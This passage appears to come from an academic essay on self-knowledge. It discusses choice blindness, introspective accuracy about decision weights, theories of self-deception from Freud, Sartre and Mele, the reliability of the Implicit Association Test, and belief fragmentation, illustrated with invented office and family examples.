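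A wider pupil doesn't establish that the person was aware of anything. In the experiment with faces, pupils also widened at swaps that people neither reported nor identified later. People may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten which they were, or their pupils may have responded to a mismatch that never reached awareness. An earlier pupil study of choice blindness attributed the widening to mental effort, which is similar to the second explanation. Grassi and colleagues think awareness more likely, because nearly everyone said afterwards that they had noticed swaps. That is good evidence that people noticed some swaps, but little evidence that they noticed the ones they neither reported nor identified later.

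### Explaining a choice one did not make

The participants in the first experiment who knowingly explained choices they hadn't made had ordinary reasons for doing so. Of the 13 who had reported only some of the swaps they noticed, 11 said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven suspected a fault in the experiment (they could give more than one answer). Of the ten who had reported none, nine assumed that wrong pictures were part of the task. One participant said something like "Huh? I did not choose that" at the first two swaps, then gave reasons for the pictures on the screen.

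Participants may find it harder to complain face to face, because the experimenter has just handed them a card and is waiting for an answer, and objecting is almost accusing him of cheating. The card trick also gives them good reason to doubt their own memory, since photographs don't normally change places by themselves.

Suppose Ruth picks one of two spreadsheet templates, but Daniel brings her the other by mistake and asks what she liked about it. She could answer "the wide columns" in four different situations. If she has noticed the mistake and is being polite, she knows that this wasn't why she chose, so she isn't confabulating. If she has decided that she is happy with this template after all, the wide columns may really be what she likes about it now. If she trusts Daniel over her memory and concludes that she must have picked this template, she is confabulating. If she notices nothing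 at all, she is also confabulating, and this is the only case in which she is blind to the difference between what she chose and what she got.

The 2005 result therefore doesn't show that people failed to notice 87% of the swaps. Grassi and colleagues go further and say that their results suggest no failure of detection, which seems too strong given how many swapped faces people neither reported nor identified. Politeness can't be the whole explanation either. In the experiment with the fake Windows error, students used a button labelled "I chose the other card" for only about one swap in five, even though it was always on the screen. Some of them may have blamed their own clicking, but it would be surprising if they had all noticed. Nobody can tell from these computer experiments how many people failed to notice the original card trick.

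Part of the original claim holds even if most people do notice. Eight of the ten people who reported nothing said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen, though they had rejected that picture seconds earlier. If people can knowingly make up such reasons on demand, a fluent and sensible explanation is weak evidence that someone is describing her actual reason.

### Comparing stated reasons with actual choices

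Choice blindness experiments test whether people know what they chose. To test whether people know why they chose it, researchers need a measure of their reasons that doesn't depend on what they say. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, inferred people's reasons from a long series of choices. Their five studies had 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic.

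The standard model of such choices gives each attribute a weight *w*, multiplies it by how well the option does on that attribute, *a*, and adds up the results:

*V* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉.

A person is more likely to choose the higher-valued option, but not certain to. The chance of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^(−β(*V*_A − *V*_B))), where *V*_A and *V*_B are the values of the two options and a larger β means more consistent choices.

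People also take shortcuts, and the researchers allowed for three. A person may use only one attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, except that someone who uses only one attribute cannot also weigh several equally. This makes six possible methods, including the standard model.

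The methods can lead to different choices, and over 100 choices these differences add up, which is how the researchers could tell the methods apart. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for kitchen, and home B scores 0.6 and 0.1. The standard model values A at 0.575 and B at 0.47, so with β = 10 she would choose A about 74% of the time. If she looks only at size, she will favour B. She will also favour B if she considers only which home is better on each attribute, because B then gets the whole 0.75 for being slightly larger.

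The researchers estimated each person's weights and the probability of each method, penalising more flexible models because they can fit almost anything. To check this procedure, they simulated choosers with known weights and methods. It identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Only 40% of the real participants appeared to use the standard model. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they could have mistaken an accurate report of a shortcut for an error.

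After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had considered and named the most important one. They also read a description of each shortcut and rated how well it fitted what they had done. Morris and colleagues then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine estimated from their choices, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people still left averages of 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% identified it completely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

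### Participants, observers and experts

High accuracy alone doesn't refute Nisbett and Wilson, because people could have inferred their weights by watching themselves choose. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each of a separate group of observers the full record of one participant's choices. The observers saw the same tables and clicked the same buttons as the participant. Unlike the participants, they earned a bonus for correctly reporting how the participant had chosen.

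The observers did fairly well, with correlations averaging about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The choosers' correlations were higher, by 0.17 and 0.25 respectively, and they were also more likely to identify the method correctly. An outsider who sees every choice can therefore work out much, but not all, of what the chooser knows.

Choosers might have been more accurate than observers because they already knew things about themselves, such as that they had always hated small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and race did no better than other observers. These checks are fairly crude, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled the explanation out.

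Decision scientists underestimated how accurately people could report what mattered to their choices. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 of them and asked them to predict the results. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and estimated weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. However, the experts' prediction that 36% of people would report their method completely correctly was almost exactly right. So they seem to have underestimated how well people know what mattered to a decision, not people's self-knowledge in general.

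The task probably made self-knowledge easier than it often is. The relevant attributes were in a table, and the instructions at the start told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing (though not that they would have to report it). The task also could not detect influences outside the table, such as position, which affected choices in the stocking experiment. In this study, the researchers removed anyone who chose the left-hand or right-hand option more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to exclude careless participants, but it would also remove the people whom position influenced most.

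So the two results are compatible. A woman choosing a flat may know that she cares three times as much about size as about the kitchen, without knowing that she tends to prefer whichever flat she saw last.

Individual accuracy also varied widely around the average, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's questionnaire ratings of their own self-insight did not predict who would be accurate. Ruth's confidence that she knows why she rechecks Daniel's work is therefore at most weak evidence that she does.

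### Direct access and self-interpretation

Philosophers who favour direct access think people can detect at least some of their mental states without inferring them. Locke compared this to an "internal Sense". Self-interpretation theorists think people know their own minds largely as they know other people's, by interpreting evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Carruthers accepts that people can introspect inner speech and visual imagery, but thinks they have to interpret themselves to know what they believe and want.

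The psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests why people might infer their own thoughts without feeling that they are doing so. A chess master seems simply to see that a move is strong, although the impression depends on years of learning. Everyone is an expert at attributing thoughts to people, so they may not notice that they are interpreting their own. Gopnik also points out that children learn to say that they used to believe something false at about the same age as they learn to say it of others. If children could look directly at their own beliefs, one would expect them to manage this for themselves first, although both abilities might be delayed because children are slow to learn what a false belief is.

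The stocking experiment fits Carruthers's theory well. Nothing that a shopper saw, felt or said to herself indicated that position mattered, and common sense suggests that it doesn't, so she denied it. But a defender of direct access can also accept this result, by claiming that people have direct access only to their decisions and not to what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson held a similar view.

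Unnoticed swaps of the chosen picture are harder to explain if people have direct access to their preferences than if they infer them by interpreting themselves. Someone who infers her preference will treat the card in her hand as evidence of what she wanted, and will explain that preference without hesitation. Someone with direct access should find that she prefers the other face, unless her preference was too weak or brief to last. Swaps that people notice don't favour either view, because a person can notice one just by remembering which picture she picked, as she would remember which cup she drank from, without knowing her reasons.

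People can be right about what they chose but wrong about why, or the reverse. The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked but were wrong about the cause. Someone choosing between photographs of faces may know that she is going by the eyes, then forget the face and accept the wrong photograph a minute later. If she then praises its eyes, she will be wrong about which face she chose but right about what she was looking for.

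The choosers' advantage over observers is the best evidence here for direct access, and Morris and colleagues suggest introspection as a plausible source of that advantage. It counts against any theory on which a person knows only what an observer of her behaviour could know. It doesn't count against Carruthers, because on his theory choosers can interpret evidence that observers don't have. For example, a chooser may have said "too small" to herself forty times, pictured herself in the kitchen, or felt disappointed by a low score for size.

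Researchers could try to distinguish between the two explanations by having people repeat the days of the week aloud while they choose, which makes inner speech difficult. If choosers lost most of their advantage over observers, they had probably been relying on inner speech. If they kept it, Carruthers could still say they had relied on images and feelings, so the experiment could provide stronger evidence against direct access than against his view. Morris and colleagues propose a different test, in which a subtle visual cue changes how much weight people give to an attribute. A person who correctly reported the change could hardly have inferred it from common beliefs about how people choose.

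Under both theories, Ruth's explanation has some authority but isn't conclusive. If she rechecks because of the auditors, she should be rechecking everyone's sheets, and should stop when the audit is over. Both she and her colleagues can find out whether she does.

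## Whether unconscious attitudes conflict with stated beliefs

Freud thought that people have unconscious wishes that conflict with their conscious ones. If Ruth notices a wish to see Daniel fail and rejects it, the wish loses its force and she can remember having had it. If she represses it, the wish keeps its force, but she has no memory of it, and it appears only indirectly, in dreams or symptoms. She would then want Daniel both to do well and to fail, but only the wish for him to do well would appear in her inner speech.

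A stated belief might similarly conflict with something hidden. Suppose Ruth's brother Tom has a sixteen-year-old son, Leo. Tom has found a bag of cannabis in Leo's coat, the school has rung about missed lessons, and money has twice gone missing from Tom's wallet. Tom tells everyone that Leo doesn't take drugs, and he seems to mean it, but he no longer leaves his wallet in the hall.

### Freud's censor and Sartre's objection

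Freud compared the unconscious to an entrance hall crowded with impulses, with consciousness in a smaller room next door. A door-keeper, the censor, stands between the rooms and turns back any impulse he disapproves of. Freud admitted the picture was crude and even incorrect, but thought it was a fair approximation.

Freud's evidence for the door-keeper was that patients resisted a treatment they had asked for. When the analyst came near something painful, a patient would raise one objection after another and seem to forget what he had already accepted. Once they had dealt with the topic, he became reasonable again. Tom might likewise talk sensibly about other people's children but turn sarcastic and oddly slow when a friend mentions Leo's coat. Freud could say that the door-keeper is holding the thought "Leo takes drugs" in the entrance hall.

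Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness*, asked which part of the patient resists the analyst. It can't be the ego, the part that the patient thinks of as himself, because the ego doesn't know the truth and so can't tell that the analyst is getting close to it. It can't be the repressed impulse either, because on Freud's account the impulse is trying to reach consciousness. That leaves the censor, which lets hunger and thirst through and stops other impulses. Sartre argued that the censor couldn't choose between them without knowing what it was stopping. He also held that all knowing includes awareness of knowing, so the censor would have to be aware of a wish in order to avoid being aware of it. Freud had introduced the censor to explain how a person could do that, so on Sartre's view Freud had only moved the problem from the person to the censor.

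Sartre called self-deception "bad faith". He thought a single, undivided consciousness was responsible for it, which made it unstable. Someone in bad faith wavers between sincerity and cynicism and may suddenly admit the truth. On this view, Tom knows about Leo, at least dimly, and we should expect this to trouble him some nights.

Sartre's argument is weakest where it infers knowing from choosing. An email filter stops some messages and passes others without being aware of any of them. Tom's attention might likewise move away from the coat because thinking about it is unpleasant, even though no part of him has concluded that Leo takes drugs. But Freud's censor also sees through some disguises and recognises when an analyst is close to the truth. Boag points out that Freud rejected the idea of several knowers in one person and proposed that the same consciousness attends to different groups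 of ideas in turn, so Freud couldn't easily say that the censor is a second mind. Sartre's objection therefore works well against a clever censor, but not against a simple mechanism that avoids whatever is unpleasant.

### Self-deception without a hidden belief

Mele argues in *Real Self-Deception* (1998) that ordinary self-deception requires no censor and no hidden belief. He thinks it looks paradoxical only because philosophers model it on lying. A liar typically believes the truth, so if Tom deceives himself about whether Leo takes drugs, he would have to believe both that Leo does and that he doesn't. A liar also deceives on purpose, so Tom would have to carry out a plan to fool himself while knowing the plan. Mele points out that people can cause false beliefs without doing either. For example, he once told his son that some keys were on the desk because he wrongly believed it himself.

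Mele gives four conditions that are jointly enough for a person to deceive himself in coming to believe something.

1. The belief is false.
2. What the person wants to be true biases how he treats the evidence.
3. This bias causes the belief (and not through some freakish chain of events).
4. The evidence he has supports the opposite conclusion better.

Tom has presumably believed for years that Leo doesn't take drugs, so he is keeping a belief rather than acquiring one, but Mele thinks the same biases can be at work. Tom may dismiss evidence that would convince him about anyone else's son, deciding that the bag must belong to a friend. He may even count the bag in Leo's favour, reasoning that a boy with something to hide would have hidden it better. His thoughts may drift elsewhere whenever he remembers the missed lessons. If he investigates, he may ring the one teacher who has always liked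 Leo. He could do all of this without ever believing that Leo takes drugs or intending to mislead himself.

Mele describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that shows this sort of bias. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, who were in no danger, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. In a study that described a milder risk, the two groups of women were equally convinced. The women who were heavy consumers may have read the article more critically, or less carefully. It would be strange to suppose that they had first believed it and then hidden the belief from themselves.

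The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim claimed to have found people who hold two contradictory beliefs at once. They played people recordings of voices. Some listeners denied that a recording was of their own voice, but their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise themselves. Mele replies that the body may react to a voice before the listener has any belief, conscious or unconscious, about whose it is. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the listeners may have been reacting only to a familiar voice.

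George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to hold an arm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The researchers then told some people that greater tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that lower tolerance was. On a second attempt, people's times tended to shift in the direction they had been told was healthy, although most denied trying to change them. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them unconsciously believed they had tried. Mele thinks this belief explains nothing, because wanting good news and thinking that a longer time would be good news is enough to make someone keep her arm in the water.

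The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who isn't conscious of lying won't sweat or stammer. Mele also argues that if Gur and Sackheim are right, an unconscious belief in the truth might make the liar sweat anyway, so he would lie better without that belief.

The strongest evidence that Tom knows Leo takes drugs is that Tom moves his wallet from the hall. Mele answers that Tom may believe that Leo doesn't take drugs while suspecting that he might. Mele counts a person as believing something if their confidence in it is above 50%, so Tom believes that Leo doesn't take drugs if he is 80% confident of it. If he also thinks that £50 would go missing if he were wrong, leaving the wallet in the hall has an expected cost of 0.2 × £50 = £10, so it still makes sense to move it.

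Some critics think this leaves out the tension in a self-deceived person. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, says that such a person is "at some level aware" of information that would lead her to the right belief. That may well be true of Tom, since he found the bag, but he could be aware of the bag without believing what it indicates. Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, argues that Mele's approach can explain one kind of tension better than its rivals if we describe self-deceivers as more convinced than their evidence warrants. Tom's 80% might be an example if a neutral observer would have said 20%.

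Another objection concerns why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. Tom would also like his car's brakes to be sound, but he has a garage test them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, philosophers who think self-deception is intentional claim that an intention helps explain this selectivity. Mele replies that a strong desire to avoid a particular mistake can block the bias, so no hidden intention is needed. This explains the brakes case, but a father could also suffer badly for missing a drug problem. Mele would need to add that Tom feels this possible harm less vividly, or that the thought of Leo taking drugs hurts him much more than the thought of faulty brakes.

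Tom's case gives us little reason to prefer Freud's or Sartre's account, though it doesn't refute either. Behaviour that doesn't fit mere suspicion would be better evidence of a hidden belief. If Tom quietly paid a large deposit to a drug clinic in Leo's name, we could no longer believe that his doubt was only 20%.

### The Implicit Association Test

Tom's friends can only guess at his attitudes from what he does. An implicit measure infers a person's attitude from the speed or errors of their responses. The best-known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. Gawronski (2019) traces the IAT to research on implicit memory, in which past experience affects people's responses even though they don't remember it. This origin helps explain why psychologists have often assumed that the attitudes the IAT measures are unconscious.

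Suppose a tester wants to compare Ruth's attitudes to Daniel and to another colleague, Priya. Names and words appear on a screen one at a time, and Ruth sorts them as quickly as she can with two keys. In one part of the test, Daniel's name shares a key with words like "sloppy", and Priya's shares a key with words like "careful". In the other part, the names swap keys. If Ruth associates Daniel with sloppiness, she should be faster when his name shares a key with "sloppy". These invented times are for four responses in each part, though a real test has many more.

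| Names and words on the same key | Times (milliseconds) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel with "sloppy", Priya with "careful" | 520, 610, 750, 880 | 690 |
| Daniel with "careful", Priya with "sloppy" | 600, 720, 860, 1,060 | 810 |

The usual score, *D*, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of all the times together. Here it is 120/178, or about 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting large scores just because their times vary a lot.

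Ruth could get this score without distrusting Daniel. The test compares two people, so she may just associate Priya with exceptional care. Or she may have heard years of office jokes about Daniel's arithmetic without believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar dispute over whether tests of racial attitudes reveal beliefs or only associations people have picked up from their culture.

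Ruth's score might also be different next week. In 2020 Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between people's scores on two occasions at about 0.5. Replication Index, a blog critical of implicit measures, gives a similar correlation of 0.52 between the race IAT and a shorter version. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 means that someone who scores above average once has only a two-in-three chance of doing so again. The test is therefore reliable enough to compare large groups but not to diagnose one person.

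The correlation between IAT scores and behaviour is lower still. Greenwald and colleagues estimated it at 0.27 in 2009, but in 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues put it at about 0.15 for race and ethnicity, which means that the scores account for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. A larger analysis in 2019 by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found that the correlation varied greatly with how well the test matched the behaviour, and averaged 0.37 in the 13 studies with the most suitable methods. Questionnaires predicted behaviour no better on average. So IAT scores probably reflect something relevant to behaviour, but they are poor evidence that a hidden attitude controls it.

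### Whether people can predict their own scores

If the attitudes behind IAT scores were unconscious, people shouldn't be able to predict their scores. In 2014 Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five IATs, each comparing two social groups, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. They were equally accurate whether the researchers had described the scores as true attitudes or as associations learned from the culture.

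*Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited*, a meta-analysis of 17 exact replications, found that participants in every one could predict their scores on tests of implicit attitudes. The average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.56 after a statistical correction, with 0.61 in laboratories and 0.37 online. Hahn ran or closely supervised all the replications, so independent ones would be useful. If the result is right, many implicit attitudes are unconscious only in the sense that people don't usually attend to them, like the unattended feelings William James described. They are not repressed in Freud's sense, because people can report them when asked.

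The predictions might instead come from people's stated attitudes. If Ruth openly prefers Priya, and her IAT score favours Priya too, she can predict the score without noticing any automatic reaction. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* tested this in experiments that included people whose stated and implicit attitudes differed. The relationship between predictions and implicit attitudes had a strength of 0.38 when the two kinds of attitude agreed, but only 0.11 when they differed (0 would mean no relationship).

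That is a serious problem for Hahn's interpretation, because the people whose implicit attitudes differ from their stated ones are the ones who might have an attitude they don't know about. However, the experiments used attitudes that participants had learned during the study. Someone who has felt uneasy around a group for years has had more opportunity to notice the feeling than those participants had.

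People also seem to know which of their reactions are stronger without knowing how strong they are. According to Goedderz (2023), participants who predict the pattern of their scores still tend to underestimate and mislabel them, and people are often surprised by their results. In the same way, a man can know that spiders bother him more than dogs do and still be surprised to learn that he has a phobia. The gap between stated and implicit attitudes is wider among people who are keener to avoid appearing biased, so some of it may come from people who know what they feel but decline to say it.

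Replication Index goes further and claims that there is no evidence of prejudice outside awareness. But people whose test results differed from their stated attitudes predicted those results poorly, which is at least some evidence, though an unreliable test could also explain the poor predictions.

### Whether changing scores changes behaviour

If implicit attitudes cause behaviour, changing them should change what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies that had tried to change them. Calvin Lai's *Experimentally Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?* (2018) counts 492 experiments with 87,418 participants, on topics from racial attitudes to self-esteem and moral identity.

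Scores changed most when researchers had people associate concepts with each other, gave them a goal or put demands on their mental resources. Changes in behaviour were generally trivial. Forscher and colleagues also looked for mediation, where a procedure changes behaviour by changing the score, and found none.

One explanation is that the attitudes don't cause the behaviour. Another is that some procedures change people's test scores without changing their attitudes. For example, someone who has to remember a long number while sorting words may well get a different score, but the task is unlikely to have changed what she thinks of her colleagues.

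Alternatively, the effect on behaviour may be real but too small to detect. Suppose a procedure moves scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of score moves behaviour by 0.15. Behaviour should then shift by 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a single experiment would need about 7,700 people in each group. Pooling studies helps, but the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior* says that only a small percentage of the studies examined behaviour or lasting change. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against large effects on behaviour, but it can't rule out small ones.

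### Other evidence for unconscious influence

In 2014 the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that most claims of unconscious influence on decisions rest on poor tests of awareness. They proposed four criteria for a good test. It should be reliable, so that irrelevant things don't affect it. It should be relevant, covering the information that guided the decision. It should be immediate, because people forget. And it should be sensitive, giving people as much help in reporting what they know as they had in using it.

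A gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues shows why tests of awareness need to be sensitive. Players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. They seemed to start avoiding the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them, and many psychologists took this as evidence of an unconscious hunch. But the experimenters had asked fairly general questions about the game, which can miss things players know. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players detailed questions about each deck, and those who were choosing well could usually say which decks were better.

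Newell and Shanks's criteria may sometimes be too demanding. A very detailed question can draw a player's attention to something she hadn't noticed, and she then counts as having been aware of it all along. Still, experimenters need to question people properly before claiming that they didn't know something.

The evidence from behavioural priming is weaker. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with automatic timing and a larger sample, and found no effect. In a second experiment they led half of the experimenters to expect slower walking, and only those experimenters' participants slowed down. The students in the 1996 study may also have been responding to the experimenters' expectations.

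Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues later reviewed 70 close replications of social priming studies. Of the 18 that included one of the original researchers, 12 found a significant effect, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. Meta-analyses of published studies are more favourable to priming. The one by Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the independent replications seem more trustworthy.

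It has become doubtful that stray words and images routinely steer complicated behaviour without people knowing it. Some priming effects are still reliable. For example, people recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". Neither the stocking experiment nor the evidence that people don't notice how they judge distance depends on priming.

### Whether the mind divides into two systems

Many psychologists would say that Ruth's unease about Daniel comes from fast thinking, which is automatic, effortless, unconscious and hard to stop. They would attribute her statement "I trust him" to slow thinking, which is deliberate, effortful, conscious and controlled.

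David Melnikoff and Bargh objected in 2018 that these four features don't reliably go together. A skilled typist means to type and can stop whenever she likes, but typing takes her little effort and she may be unable to say where the keys are, so it doesn't fit clearly into either fast or slow thinking. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and the theory allows for only two. They argued that nobody had shown that the other 14 were rare.

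Wim De Neys disputes a different assumption, that people need slow thinking to correct their fast mistakes. For example, if a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10p, though the answer is 5p. With Bence Bago, De Neys had people give a first answer quickly, while remembering a visual pattern, and then think again for as long as they liked. Those who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time. De Neys proposes that fast thinking can produce several competing intuitions, and that people start to deliberate when none is clearly stronger than the others. He also doubts that the dispute over whether there are really two kinds of thinking can be settled, or that it matters much.

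If De Neys is right, we can't assume that Ruth's trust is slow and her unease fast. Both may come to her at once, and she may recheck Daniel's sheet because she has thought about it and can't decide between them. Even if there are two kinds of thinking, there need not be two thinkers, since Ruth can add figures both in her head and on paper and still be one person.

### Belief, alief or neither

Ruth might recheck Daniel's work because she is slightly unsure of him and a mistake would be expensive. But suppose her reactions are much stronger than this would explain. She sincerely says that he is as reliable as anyone, but her stomach tightens when his sheets arrive, and she checks them three times. We could describe her in at least three ways.

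She may have two conflicting beliefs, one that guides what she says and one that guides her checking. Philosophers often resist calling implicit attitudes beliefs because these attitudes behave so oddly. Bendana (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, argues that if minds are fragmented, with different information available in different circumstances, this oddness does not stop them from being beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that Donald Davidson also thought a person could believe two contradictory things, as long as the two beliefs were kept separate.

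Alternatively, Ruth may have one belief and a lower-level reaction that conflicts with it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls such a reaction an alief. In her example, a visitor on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon is sure that the glass will hold, but she trembles and wants to get off. The visitor's alief combines an impression of a long drop, a feeling of fear and an urge to retreat. It is automatic and doesn't respond to evidence as a belief would.

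Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that in some cases there is no definite answer to what a person believes. On his view, believing that Daniel is reliable means having many dispositions, such as to say so aloud, to say it silently to oneself, to rely on his figures and to feel surprised when he makes a mistake. Ruth has some of these dispositions and lacks others, so it would be misleading to say either that she believes it or that she doesn't. Similarly, a small child may say "Daddy is a doctor" without really understanding it. At some stage the child half believes it, and there need be no exact moment when she starts to believe it fully. Schwitzgebel objects that Gendler's approach relies too heavily on what Ruth sincerely says to determine what she believes.

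One way to tell a belief from an alief is to see what changes it. If Ruth relaxes after seeing a year's records in which Daniel made fewer mistakes than anyone else, her unease was probably part of a belief about his work. If the records convince her but her stomach still tightens, her unease looks more like an alief. Reading the engineer's report won't stop the visitor on the walkway from trembling, although crossing the walkway fifty times might. This test isn't conclusive, because beliefs can resist evidence too, as Tom's does.

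The evidence also doesn't always favour Gendler. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points to experiments in which people reacted more warmly to someone after learning that he was disliked by a person they disliked. If implicit attitudes were only associations, linking him with a disliked person should have made the reaction colder. The participants seem to have drawn an inference, as people do with beliefs.

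We can also see whether the attitude enters into plans. An alief could make Ruth tense when she sees Daniel's name, but it would be less likely to make her book an extra hour every Thursday because his sheets arrive on Wednesday night. To plan that, she has to combine her doubt about his work with what she knows about the schedule. Tom's decision to keep his wallet upstairs likewise requires at least a suspicion of Leo, not just an alief.

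Two conflicting beliefs should also produce an orderly pattern. Ruth might consistently rely on Daniel in meetings and consistently doubt him at her desk. If instead she is calm about one sheet and anxious about the next, at the same desk on the same afternoon, and can't say why, Schwitzgebel's description seems better. No experiment could refute him outright, though, because he can accept every fact about how Ruth behaves and still deny that there is a further fact about what she believes. The other two descriptions are useful only if they predict something about her that we hadn't already observed.

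An IAT score can't show which of the three accounts is right, since all of them allow Ruth to be faster when Daniel shares a key with "sloppy". But they have different implications for whether she is a unified agent. If she has two conflicting beliefs, it is doubtful that she has one set of beliefs. If she has an alief, she may still have one set, but her beliefs don't fully control what she does. If Schwitzgebel is right, she may be sincere when she says "I trust him", but we can't call her report simply true or false.

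## How one mind can hold contradictory beliefs

If Ruth relies on Daniel's figures in meetings but doubts them at her desk, she may have two contradictory beliefs about him. Her unease and the consequences of a mistake make her case hard to judge, so it helps to start with a simpler one, that of a man who is confused about the streets of his own town.

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby describes a man called Magellan who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two streets are parallel. He has never had all three beliefs in mind at once. When people ask him the way, he sometimes gives directions that fit the first two beliefs and sometimes directions that fit the third. Norby adapted the case from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1982 that he had once made the same mistake about a street and a railway line in Princeton.

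### Two maps of one town

Theorists who represent a person's beliefs by a single set of possible worlds, the ones he has not ruled out, cannot represent Magellan's beliefs. Suppose each street runs either north-south or east-west, which allows four layouts.

| Apple Street | Banana Street | Beliefs that conflict with this layout |
|---|---|---|
| North-south | North-south | Banana Street runs east-west |
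| North-south | East-west | The streets are parallel |
| East-west | North-south | All three |
| East-west | East-west | Apple Street runs north-south |

Every layout conflicts with at least one of Magellan's beliefs, so the set contains no worlds. He counts as believing a claim if no world in the set makes it false. With an empty set, he would therefore count as believing every claim, including that Apple Street is made of cheese.

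Replacing the beliefs with credences doesn't remove the problem. At least one of the three beliefs is false in any possible world, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. If Magellan had a single coherent set of credences, he would therefore have to be no more than two-thirds confident of at least one of them. But he might act on each of them without hesitation.

Lewis concluded that his own beliefs had been divided into consistent fragments that guided him at different times. Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). Two fragments are enough to describe Magellan's beliefs. One allows only the layout in which Apple Street runs north-south and Banana Street east-west, and the other allows the two layouts in which the streets are parallel. Frank Ramsey had described belief as a map by which we steer. Egan, borrowing from Seth Yalcin, suggests an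 atlas instead, from which a person uses different maps on different occasions.

Egan objects to modelling people like Magellan with a single, inconsistent map, because they don't behave as if they had one. It is hard to say what someone would do if he thought his town had an impossible layout, but he might give up or choose turnings at random. Magellan instead behaves in two ways that are each sensible but don't fit together.

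People with the same three beliefs can also have different fragments. In Egan's version of Lewis's case, Lewis always treats the street and the railway as parallel, but which way he points for north depends on whether he is walking along the street or riding the train. Both of his fragments therefore include the belief that the two are parallel, but in one they run north-south and in the other they run east-west. He never acts as though they were at right angles, whereas Magellan sometimes does.

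### Predicting which belief will guide someone

To predict what Magellan will say, we also need to know when he uses each map. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent a person by an access table, which lists the information available to her in each kind of situation. They give the example of a crime witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but just as confidently produces a sketch of a fat man with no beard when she works with a police artist.

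| Situation | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Recognising the man in a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
| Describing him to an artist | He had a fat, beardless face |

She never hesitates, so it would be wrong to say she is unsure whether the man had a beard. It would be more accurate to say she believes both that he did and that he didn't. But that would be equally true of a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones, so only the table distinguishes the two.

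To use a table, we find the row for the person's situation and assume she will do whatever best satisfies her desires, given the information in that row. The rows can also contain credences. Suppose again that Ruth loses 10 units by checking and 1,000 if an error goes undetected. Suppose also that her credence that Daniel's sheet is right is 0.995 in meetings and 0.98 at her desk. Her expected loss from not checking is then 5 units in meetings, so she relies on the sheet, and 20 units at her desk, so she checks it.

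No single credence could explain both choices if the downsides are the same in both places, but they may differ. If checking Daniel's figures in front of everyone at a meeting would be embarrassing, the downside of a check there might be 30 units. A steady credence of 0.98 would then explain both choices, and there would be no reason to suppose that her beliefs are fragmented. Showing that they are fragmented requires ruling out this explanation first.

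Access tables can also describe people who merely fail to use what they know. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, although they already know how to spell "dreamt". When they find the answer, they become able to use spelling information they already had for a new purpose.

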